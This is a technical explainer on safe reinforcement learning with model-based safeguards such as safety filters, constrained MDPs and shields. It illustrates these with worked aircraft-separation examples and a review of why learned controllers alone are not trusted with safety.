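# Safe reinforcement learning with model-based safeguards for safety-critical control

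## Learned controllers, aircraft separation and the idea of a safeguard

Safe reinforcement learning, a field of machine learning and control engineering, deals with controllers that learn by trial and error but must never, or almost never, cause certain failures. Some methods add a safeguard, a component that is built from an explicit model of the system and restricts, corrects, replaces or checks the learned controller's decisions. Researchers apply such safeguards to drones, cars, walking robots and aircraft. Air traffic management is a good example because authorities set the minimum distances between aircraft in nautical miles (NM), which leaves little doubt about whether a controller has failed.

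In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) observe that controllers derived from a model are hard to extend to large or unfamiliar problems, while controllers learned from data tend to lack well-understood guarantees. Combining a learned controller with a model-based safeguard makes up for both weaknesses, because the learned controller handles performance and the safeguard uses the model only for safety.

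### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it so that later scores rise. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines RL as a class of methods for sequential decision making, in which each choice affects the situations that follow. At each time step, the controller receives the state, a description of the present situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and the new state. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Machine learning researchers usually write of an agent in an environment. Engineers call these a controller and a controlled system, or plant, according to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

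For a program that directs air traffic, the state might contain every aircraft's position, level, speed and destination, and an action might be an instruction to one of them to slow down. A designer could award a point for each flight that leaves the area on time, subtract a little for each instruction, since instructions add to the pilots' work, and subtract a great deal when two aircraft come too close. The designer supplies these numbers and no instructions on how to fly. Training then searches for a policy π that maximises the expected sum of rewards:

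V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Because the formula averages over outcomes, a policy can score well and still fail occasionally, which is one reason engineers do not rely on the policy alone for safety.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is again the reward, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. When one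 aircraft is catching up with another, for example, the state must include their closing speed as well as the distance between them, because the distance a minute from now depends on both. Those two quantities are enough if nothing else, such as a change of wind, affects the outcome.

In a small MDP, a program can keep a table of the long-run reward expected from every action in every state. For air traffic, the table quickly becomes too large to store. If distance and closing speed take 100 values each, one pair of aircraft has 10,000 states; ten aircraft with four such quantities each have 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that computes an action, or the expected reward of each action, from the state. The network produces an output for every state, even though most states never occurred in training. Razzaghi and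 colleagues list collision avoidance and aircraft separation among the tasks to which researchers have applied RL.

The word "model" has two uses in this literature. An RL algorithm is model-free if it learns from experience alone, and model-based if it has, or learns, the transition probabilities P. A safeguard always needs a dynamics model, meaning equations or a transition table that predict how the system moves in response to an action, but the policy under guard may come from either sort of algorithm. Hsu and colleagues write the dynamics model as

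x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)

where x is the state, u the action and d a disturbance. The disturbance covers whatever the model cannot predict: wind, wear, the behaviour of others and errors in the model itself.

### The layers of aircraft separation

Hsu and colleagues call a system safety-critical if some of its failures are so serious that avoiding them is a hard requirement, whatever the gain in speed or comfort. They call the states it must never enter the failure set. For aircraft, this set obviously includes collisions, but authorities set the limit at a much greater distance, the separation minima. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines these minima in its *ATM Operational Concept Document* (ATM is air traffic management) as the smallest displacements that keep the risk of collision acceptable. In the United States,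 *Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rulebook for controllers, prescribes 5 miles for en-route traffic below about 60,000 feet and 10 miles above that. It permits 3 miles in designated areas up to about 23,000 feet, where surveillance is good enough. Two aircraft that come closer than the minimum without vertical separation are in loss of separation.

ICAO divides collision prevention into three layers. The first, strategic conflict management, happens mostly before departure. Planners design routes, limit how many flights enter an area at once and adjust their timing. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of assigning eastbound aircraft to odd altitudes and westbound aircraft to even ones, which prevents most head-on encounters.

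Separation provision, usually the work of air traffic controllers, deals with the conflicts that remain after planning. ICAO breaks it into four steps: detect a conflict from present positions and predicted paths, formulate a solution, communicate it, and monitor the aircraft until the hazard has passed. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) illustrate how many choices a controller has for a single aircraft, with 72 headings at 5-degree intervals and about 20 levels at 1,000-foot intervals between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. Researchers design most learned air traffic controllers for separation provision.

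Collision avoidance is the last resort. It includes the pilot's lookout, but airliners rely chiefly on onboard equipment, which according to Katz and colleagues is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and extends each path in a straight line. If the paths come too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and selects whichever gives more vertical separation. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016), the crew nominally receives a traffic warning 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and an instruction to manoeuvre 15 to 35 seconds before it. Engineers wrote TCAS as a large set of if-then rules, but for its successor, ACAS X, they computed the best policy from a probabilistic model of encounters.

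The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, calls TCAS and similar equipment a safety net that works independently of air traffic control. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains that collision avoidance has to work when separation provision has failed, so it must not depend on the same components. ICAO also excludes collision avoidance from the calculation of how safe separation provision is. The designer of a learned controller for separation therefore has to make it safe enough without relying on TCAS to catch its mistakes.

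Together, the layers have a strong safety record. Katz and colleagues report that jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, to more than 75 million flight hours a year, while the rate of mid-air collisions fell nearly a hundredfold, to about one in 650 million flight hours. At present traffic, that is one collision worldwide every eight or nine years.

### An encounter between two aircraft

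Two aircraft fly the same route at the same level, one behind the other, and must stay 5 nautical miles (NM) apart. The follower is 60 knots faster than the leader. A knot is 1 NM per hour, so the gap shrinks by 1 NM each minute. The follower can slow by at most 20 knots per minute, and the leader holds its speed. The automated controller of Kent and colleagues can also change an aircraft's level or move it to a parallel lane 3.5 NM to the side. In this example speed is the only control, so the gap and the closing speed are enough to describe the situation at any moment.

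At full braking, the follower takes three minutes to lose its 60 knots of excess speed. Its closing speed falls steadily from 60 knots to zero, averaging 30 knots, or half a nautical mile per minute, so the gap shrinks by 1.5 NM. The table shows this manoeuvre from two starting gaps.

| Minutes of full braking | Closing speed (knots) | Gap if it starts at 6.5 NM | Gap if it starts at 6 NM |
|---|---|---|---|
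| 0 | 60 | 6.50 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 40 | 5.67 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 20 | 5.17 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

When the two aircraft are 6 NM apart, they are still legally separated, but loss of separation is already unavoidable. Even if the follower immediately brakes as hard as it can, the gap drops below 5 NM after about 76 seconds and reaches a minimum of 4.5 NM. To prevent this, the follower had to start braking at least half a minute earlier, when the gap was 6.5 NM.

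Other closing speeds have other limits. Braking from a closing speed of c knots uses up c²/2400 NM, so the follower can still preserve separation only if the gap is at least

5 + c²/2400 NM.

The limit is 5.17 NM at a closing speed of 20 knots, 6.5 NM at 60 and 11 NM at 120. Doubling the closing speed quadruples the extra room the follower needs, so no single warning distance suits every encounter.

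The safe set contains every state from which some sequence of allowed actions avoids failure forever. Here, it consists of the states that satisfy this inequality and those in which the gap is at least 5 NM and is not shrinking. It is smaller than the set of states that have not yet failed. Hsu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

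A set of states is controlled invariant if, from each state in it, some action keeps the system inside the set. The same then holds at the next state, and at every state after that. If the set contains no failures, checking the immediate future is therefore enough to show that the system can stay safe for ever. The table column that begins at 6.5 NM illustrates controlled invariance, since after each minute of braking the gap is exactly at the limit for the new, lower closing speed.

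The inequality describes the largest safe set, but smaller ones exist. For example, the states in which the follower is at least 5 NM behind and no faster than the leader also form a safe set, because the follower can match the leader's speed indefinitely. But a controller confined to these states could never let an aircraft get closer to the one ahead, and would waste a good deal of airspace. Hsu and colleagues make the same point about a robot that avoids every collision by never moving. Finding some safe set is usually easy, but it is hard to find one large enough for the controller to do its job.

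### Correction at run time and proof beforehand

A dynamics model can help a learned policy during operation or before deployment. During operation, a safety filter uses the model to check each action the policy proposes and changes it only when needed. Suppose the gap is 6.6 NM, the closing speed is 60 knots, and the policy proposes to hold speed for the next minute. The model predicts a gap of 5.6 NM, still closing at 60 knots, which is far outside the safe set. Full braking would instead reduce the closing speed to 40 knots and leave a gap of 5.77 NM, just inside the limit of 5.67 NM at that speed. The filter therefore slows the aircraft by 20 knots. At a gap of 10 NM, it would have allowed the policy's proposed action. The filter doesn't depend on how the network chooses its actions, so it can guard a policy that nobody understands, but it requires a usable model and enough time to compute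 at every step.

Engineers can also prove properties of the policy itself before it is used in flight. An engineer states a property, for example that the network never outputs "hold speed" when the gap is between 6.5 and 7 NM and the closing speed is between 55 and 60 knots. A verification program then either proves that the property holds for every state in that region or returns a state in which the network violates it. The engineer uses the dynamics model to choose the property. In this example, the arithmetic above shows that holding speed for a minute anywhere in the region takes the aircraft out of the safe set. Nothing has to intervene in flight, but the proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state.

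### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

An absolute guarantee is a proof that failure cannot occur under any behaviour the model allows. Hsu and colleagues call this robust safety, which requires the controller to avoid the failure set for every sequence of disturbances within stated bounds. The gap needed between the aircraft depends on those bounds. So far, the leader in the encounter has held its speed. If the model also allows the leader to slow by up to 10 knots per minute, the follower's braking reduces the closing speed by only 10 knots per minute in the worst case. Cancelling 60 knots then takes six minutes and 3 NM, and the limit rises from 6.5 to 8 NM. If the leader may slow as sharply as the follower, no gap is large enough, because this simple model sets no minimum speed for the leader.

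An "absolute" guarantee is therefore still conditional. Hsu and colleagues answer the common objection that safety guarantees are impossible to keep by explaining that a guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular kind of failure. The automotive industry calls such a set of conditions an operational design domain.

A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the chance of failure stays below a stated number over a stated period. If leaders slow down in at most one such encounter in a thousand, a follower that respects the 6.5 NM limit keeps its separation with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, and the extra 1.5 NM becomes available for traffic. The period matters because, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of one kind of safety filter, points out, an event with a tiny probability at each step will almost surely happen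 at some point if the system runs for ever. If the risk of failure is one in a million per minute, independent from minute to minute, the chance of failure is about 6 in 100,000 over an hour, and failure is nearly certain over twenty years of continuous operation.

Researchers disagree about when a probabilistic guarantee is enough. Hsu and colleagues consider it suitable for uncertain settings with limited stakes, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, but warn that in high-stakes fields a statistical assessment can miss the extreme events that matter most. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues the opposite, using the example of a drone that shares its airspace with other aircraft. If those aircraft may behave in any way, no action is absolutely safe, and the operator has to accept some small risk or stay on the ground. Air traffic rules combine absolute and probabilistic requirements.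 A controller must keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 NM apart, without exceptions for unlikely cases, but the 5 NM minimum is based on a judgement about what risk of collision is acceptable. Proving that separation always holds therefore still gives only a probabilistic guarantee against collisions.

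## Why deep reinforcement learning alone is not trusted with safety

Ordinary RL provides neither an absolute nor a probabilistic guarantee of safety. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that come with each main family of learned controllers, and its entry for model-free RL is "none intrinsic". There are five main objections to relying on such a controller for safety: a penalty discourages unsafe actions but does not forbid them, training involves failing, a policy may go wrong in unfamiliar situations or outside the simulator, nobody can understand a neural network by reading it, and testing cannot show that a controller meets the low failure rates aviation requires. RL researchers partly answer these objections with the constrained MDP.

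### A penalty is not a prohibition

Suppose the reward function gives a penalty of 1 for the delay a manoeuvre causes and 1,000 for a loss of separation. If an encounter will end in a loss of separation with probability p unless the controller acts, the expected penalty is 1,000p for doing nothing and 1 for manoeuvring, assuming that the manoeuvre removes the risk. The policy with the highest expected reward therefore manoeuvres only when p is above 1 in 1,000.

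In a region with 10,000 encounters a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 risk of lost separation, the optimal policy would not order a manoeuvre in any of them, and aircraft would lose separation about five times a year. Under the designer's reward, those five losses carry a total penalty of 5,000 units, while 10,000 manoeuvres would carry a penalty of 10,000. Longer training would not help, because the policy is already optimal for this reward.

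Raising the penalty to 1,000,000 units lowers the threshold to one in a million but makes learning much harder. For an encounter at that threshold, the algorithm has to estimate an average penalty of 1 unit from outcomes that are nearly always 0 and very rarely 1,000,000. The standard deviation of one outcome is about 1,000 units, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 million encounters, compared with 100,000 for the original penalty. A huge penalty also outweighs everything else in the reward, so if every flight carries some small risk, the best policy once the penalty is large enough is to keep all aircraft on the ground.

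In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against using fixed penalties for requirements that must be met. A penalty sets how much weight safety gets relative to performance, so engineers learn what level of safety it produces only by training with it. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs.

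They also show that no penalty can produce certain solutions. Suppose a designer can choose among three policies for a month of traffic. One never intervenes, which causes no delay and ten losses of separation. A moderate policy causes 60 hours of delay and five losses, and a cautious one causes 100 hours and no losses. If the designer accepts at most five losses, the moderate policy is the best. With a penalty of c hours per loss, however, no value of c makes it the best, because it beats the policy that never intervenes only if c is above 12 and the cautious policy only if c is below 8.

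Fixed penalties also did poorly at the harder levels of a recent benchmark. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Unsafe behaviour added to a cost, which had to average below 25 per episode (one run of the task). An algorithm that subtracted the cost from the reward met this limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

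### Failures during training

Without a dynamics model, an RL algorithm can learn that an action is dangerous only by taking it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counted the safety violations of a simulated car that had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. The paper tested a standard deep RL algorithm, for which a violation merely ended the episode, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a well-known safe RL algorithm. Both caused violations throughout early training. The standard algorithm's violations became rarer as it learned, but only a run with a valid safety filter had none.

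For air traffic, exploration is a serious objection only if the policy continues to learn in service. Otherwise, developers can train it in a simulator, where a collision harms nobody, and switch exploration off before it controls any real aircraft. Some researchers would like the policy to keep learning. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, see an advantage in RL's ability to adapt to the interactions of aircraft, airlines and airports by training directly in the operational environment. An algorithm that explored there would try out headings and speeds on real flights.

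### Unfamiliar situations and the step from simulator to reality

Training in a simulator avoids real failures, but safety then depends on how well the simulated traffic covers the real traffic, because the network also acts in states that were missing from its training. The follower in the earlier example has to start braking at a gap of 5 + c²/2400 NM, where c is the closing speed in knots. Suppose a network was trained on closing speeds up to 100 knots, learned the rule perfectly in that range, and extrapolates in a straight line at higher speeds. At 150 knots it would start braking at 13.3 NM instead of the correct 14.4 NM, and the gap would shrink to just under 4 NM.

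The simulator may also be wrong. If the follower can slow by 20 knots per minute in the simulator but only 15 in reality, braking from a closing speed of 60 knots uses up 2 NM instead of the 1.5 NM the policy has learned to expect. A follower that brakes at the supposedly safe gap of 6.5 NM ends up 4.5 NM behind the leader. A safeguard computed with the same wrong figure would fail too. Developers therefore often randomise the simulator's parameters during training, for example by drawing a different braking rate for each episode, so that the policy has to work across the whole range. This protects against errors in the parameters that the developers thought to randomise, but usually reduces performance somewhat.

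Ribeiro and colleagues want applicants for certification to show that the simulated environment and aircraft are similar enough to the real ones. They also report a vicious circle in which researchers suspect considerable differences between simulation and real operations but cannot study them closely because no legal framework lets them deploy the policies.

Outside air traffic control, deep RL has transferred to hardware much better than the objection suggests. Schoellig and colleagues, control engineers with no particular stake in model-free methods, credit deep RL with extending control to complex, high-dimensional systems whose dynamics change abruptly, as when a robot's foot strikes the ground. They attribute this progress to good synthetic data and massively parallel computing. In 2023 Swift, a drone with a deep RL policy trained mainly in simulation, beat three human champions at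 drone racing, winning 15 of 25 races. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how safe RL has been deployed on humanoid and aerial robots.

Policies trained in simulation can therefore work in the real world, and sometimes outperform people there. But these demonstrations measure performance rather than safety, and a drone can race extremely well and still crash often. Swift lost ten races, most of them after a collision with a gate or the other drone.

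### An opaque network

An engineer who reviews conventional software for the follower's braking can find the line that computes c²/2400 and check it. A network has no such line because, as Ribeiro and colleagues explain, its action results from combining a very large number of weights, none of which means anything by itself. They also describe a trade-off in which the algorithms that can handle many states and actions make the decisions that are hardest to explain or predict.

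A neural network's opacity matters mainly because it removes a source of evidence. Unless engineers can prove properties of the network mathematically, they have to judge it by its behaviour in tests. Opacity doesn't in itself make a controller dangerous, and transparency is a matter of degree. No person could read through a table with an action for each of a billion states either, although a program could check every entry. Explanations of individual decisions help the people who work with the system, and air traffic controllers have complained about agents whose instructions they could not follow. But knowing why the network slowed one aircraft is little help in predicting what it will do with the next.

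### The limits of testing

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of f per hour, with failures independent of one another. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−fT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below f, an engineer needs a failure-free test so long that a system with rate f would pass it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−fT) = 0.05, so fT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/f.

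This is the rule of three. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test has to last about 3 billion hours.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 systems running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

The world's jets now fly 75 million hours a year, so together they would need forty years to fly 3 billion hours. If one failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. By the same reasoning, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 3/n. A hundred flights without a crash therefore show only that the crash rate is probably below 3 per cent. Laboratory demonstrations of RL typically involve about this many trials.

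The problem of demonstrating that a system is reliable enough is older than deep RL. Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their work on it began with requirements that certain safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. They described the difficulty of demonstrating such low failure rates in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

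Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to demonstrate very low failure rates without impractically long testing and found none. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the record of faults found and corrected, still require far too much testing. Another approach is to run two separately written programs side by side. If each failed once in 32,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But testing for independence at such low rates would take as long as testing the whole system. Two networks trained in the same simulator are especially unlikely to fail independently, because neither has been trained on whatever the simulator leaves out.

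These limits apply to all software, but for conventional programs engineers can also rely on design reviews and on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. An RL policy has the further disadvantage that, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, retraining may change all the weights and so produce a new model, which would need to be certified again if its task is safety-critical. If developers retrain the network to correct a failure found in testing, the failure-free hours already collected provide little evidence that the retrained network is safe.

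Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they should do so where possible because they may otherwise miss opportunities to reduce risk. He accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

A more ambitious reply is to test in simulation. The simulator of Tomilin and colleagues runs around a million steps per second for its simpler robots on a single graphics processor. If an air traffic simulator were as fast and each step covered one second of flight, 3 billion hours would take about four months. Testers can also skip the uneventful hours. If a loss of separation can happen only in an encounter, and encounters occur once per thousand hours, then one failure per billion hours is one per million encounters. In that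 case, 3 million simulated encounters without a failure are enough.

Rare-event sampling goes further by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a sudden change of wind affects one real encounter in 1,000. A tester could include it in half the simulated encounters and count each failure in those encounters as 1/500 of a failure, because the wind change is 500 times more common in the simulation than in reality.

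These methods greatly weaken the part of the classic objection that concerns the number of test hours, but they measure the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator assumes that the change of wind affects one encounter in 1,000 and it actually affects one in 100, the estimated risk from it is ten times too low. If the simulator omits a cause of failure altogether, no number of simulated hours will reveal it. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, the tester has to know how often very rare conditions occur, which again requires a great deal of real data.

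### Constrained Markov decision processes

RL researchers have tried to answer the first objection by stating the safety requirement as a limit. A constrained MDP has a cost function c in addition to the reward r. In air traffic, c could be 1 for each loss of separation and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard objective:

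maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

J is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. The designer can set the acceptable cost directly instead of guessing a penalty. If the numbers of states and actions are small and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can solve the problem exactly.

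For deep RL, the usual approach is to let the algorithm find the penalty. It uses the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

in which the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a learned price of constraint violation". Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and estimate its average cost J_c.
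2. Replace λ by λ + α(J_c − d), or by zero if the result is negative. The step size α determines how fast the price moves.
3. Improve the policy for a while with r − λc as its reward.

The penalty for unsafe behavior rises if the policy is too dangerous and falls if it is safer than necessary. A lower penalty lets the policy pursue more reward. Kushwaha and colleagues note that under certain conditions, such as linearity, finding the best penalty also solves the original problem.

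The following invented example shows how the penalty for each loss of separation works. The limit is 2 losses of separation per simulated month, and α is 10. A manoeuvre again adds 1 unit of delay, so with a penalty of 100, the best policy manoeuvres when the risk is above 1 in 100.

| Round | Price λ | Losses of separation | Excess over the limit | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | +10 | 100 |
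| 2 | 100 | 8 | +6 | 160 |
| 3 | 160 | 4 | +2 | 180 |
| 4 | 180 | 1 | −1 | 170 |
| 5 | 170 | 0 | −2 | 150 |
| 6 | 150 | 1 | −1 | 140 |
| 7 | 140 | 3 | +1 | 150 |

The policy exceeds the limit in the first three rounds, while the penalty is still rising. It then becomes more cautious than it needs to be, and by round 7 it is over the limit again. This happens because the policy takes time to respond to a new penalty, so a penalty of 160 coincides with four losses on the way up, while a penalty of 150 coincides with only one on the way down. The penalty also keeps rising as long as the policy is over the limit, so it peaks just as the policy gets back under the limit.

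Control engineers call this integral control, in which the correction depends on the sum of all past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced the oscillation by adding the other two terms of a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, which respond to the present error and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a cycle of insufficient penalties and "severe overshooting", and proposes an extra quadratic penalty that takes effect immediately.

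*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often violations occur during training. It used PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular deep RL algorithm. The paper's own version, based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), estimates the disturbances that drive the cost and tightens the limit gradually. The table gives the share of training episodes in which simulated cars exceeded the cost limit of 25.

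| Task | Standard update | PID update | ADRC update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

The new update is clearly better, but on three of the four tasks about half the episodes still broke the limit. The rates depend heavily on the task. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, even the standard update broke the limit in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes. Violations are not dangerous in a simulator, but they rule out using the method alone to train on real aircraft.

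### What a limit on the average permits

Even after training has stabilized, a policy that satisfies the constraint can fail badly in individual episodes, because the constraint limits only the expected cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times that limit.

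An optimal policy for a constrained MDP may even have to choose actions at random. With the three policies described earlier and a limit of five losses of separation a month, the designer could toss a coin each month to choose between the policy that never intervenes and the cautious one. This would average five losses and 50 hours of delay a month, compared with 60 hours for the moderate policy, but half of all months would have ten losses of separation.

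To see how common such uneven results are, Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard safe RL algorithms on simulated robots that had to navigate among hazards. The average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, called the conditional value at risk, was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Many of the policies also exceeded the limit on average. On the easiest task, CPO's average cost was 19, below the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes, destroyed the robot's performance on that task before they made it safe.

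Results were much better for simulated robots that had to run without exceeding a speed limit. One algorithm kept even the worst tenth of episodes within the limit in every training run on three of four such tasks, and several simpler algorithms also succeeded on some of them. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference comes from how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A robot can run well below the speed limit, but the hazards in the navigation tasks may be where the robot needs to go. Air traffic seems more like navigation in this respect, since aircraft have to cross one another's routes.

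Other benchmarks confirm that an average cost can hide much worse episodes. In *CRAX*, PPO-Lagrangian has one of the best safety records, although it seldom earned a high reward. Its average cost was below the limit on seven of eight tasks at the easiest level and on all eight at both harder levels. It trained for 500 million steps, compared with about a million in most of Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, which may explain part of the difference. But *CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below the limit, so these results do not measure the worst episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports them separately for a simulated car. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 20.8 per cent of episodes, and in 13.2 per cent the cost was more than four times the limit. *Saute RL* (2022) found a similar pattern on another car task, where a Lagrangian method's cost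 during training averaged about 17 but reached 64 at the 99th percentile.

A limit on expected cost can nevertheless imply a probabilistic guarantee if the designer chooses the cost carefully. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode of T + 1 steps. The method assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, so the total cost is N − δ. Requiring the expected total to be at most zero means that E[N] ≤ δ. Since N is at least 1 whenever anything goes wrong,

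P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[N] ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.001, the policy stays safe for the whole episode with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. The condition is stricter than necessary. A policy that fails in one episode out of 10,000 but then remains unsafe for 100 steps violates it, because the expected count of unsafe steps is 0.01. The result is exact only without discounting, though the error vanishes as γ approaches 1.

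This improves on a limit of 25, but the guarantee holds only if the trained policy satisfies the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming point out that with neural networks, the Lagrangian method does not ensure that the policy satisfies even a constraint on the average. Engineers have to run the policy to check whether it satisfies the constraint, and for very small δ the rule of three applies again.

Setting the limit d to zero makes the policy more and more cautious without proving that the next episode will be safe. The excess J_c − d can then never be negative, so the penalty weight rises after every violation and never comes down. Oh and colleagues conclude that where a single failure would be catastrophic, the safety requirement should apply to every step of every episode. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such constraints as hard to learn and report that researchers often enforce them with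 safety filters outside the learning algorithm.

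## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield computed from a discrete model

A shield is a safety filter that enforces a safety rule at every step, which a limit on average cost cannot do. Before the system operates, a program uses a finite model of it to find the safe actions in each state. At run time, the shield looks up the current state and blocks any action not listed as safe. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to RL.

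### Building a shield

The engineer first writes down what must never happen. The rule may be as simple as "the gap never falls below 5 NM", or it may involve time. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A program then translates the rule into an automaton, which tracks as much of the past as the rule requires. For the tank, it tracks the time since the valve last switched. The method only works for rules whose violation can be detected within a finite time. This includes "the aircraft lands within 30 minutes" but excludes "the aircraft eventually lands", which no finite record of a flight can violate.

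Next, the engineer builds a finite model that contains only the features relevant to the rule. For aircraft separation, it can leave out fuel, destinations and schedules. Leaving out irrelevant features can make the model much smaller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) computed shields for Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The dots affect the score but not the danger, and leaving them out reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

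The model may be rough, but it has to include everything that can happen in the real system. The tank model, for instance, specifies only that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litre per second flows out.

The program then treats everything outside the controller's power as an opponent that tries to cause a failure. At each step, the controller picks an action a, the opponent picks any move d that the model permits, and the system goes from state s to state f(s, a, d). Working backwards from the failure states, the program collects the states in which the opponent can force a failure:

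D₀ = the failure states

D_{k+1} = D_k ∪ { s : for every action a there is a move d with f(s, a, d) in D_k }

D₁ adds the states in which the opponent can force a failure within one step, D₂ adds those in which it can force one within two steps, and so on. Because the model is finite, the sets eventually stop growing, and the states outside them form the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

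The shield allows an action in a safe state if every possible move by the opponent leads to another safe state. At least one such action always exists, since otherwise the recursion would have removed the state. The shield blocks only actions after which the opponent could force a failure. For the tank, the calculation involves 602 states. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres.

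If the real system does something the model rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action from then on. A designer therefore needs a separate response for that case.

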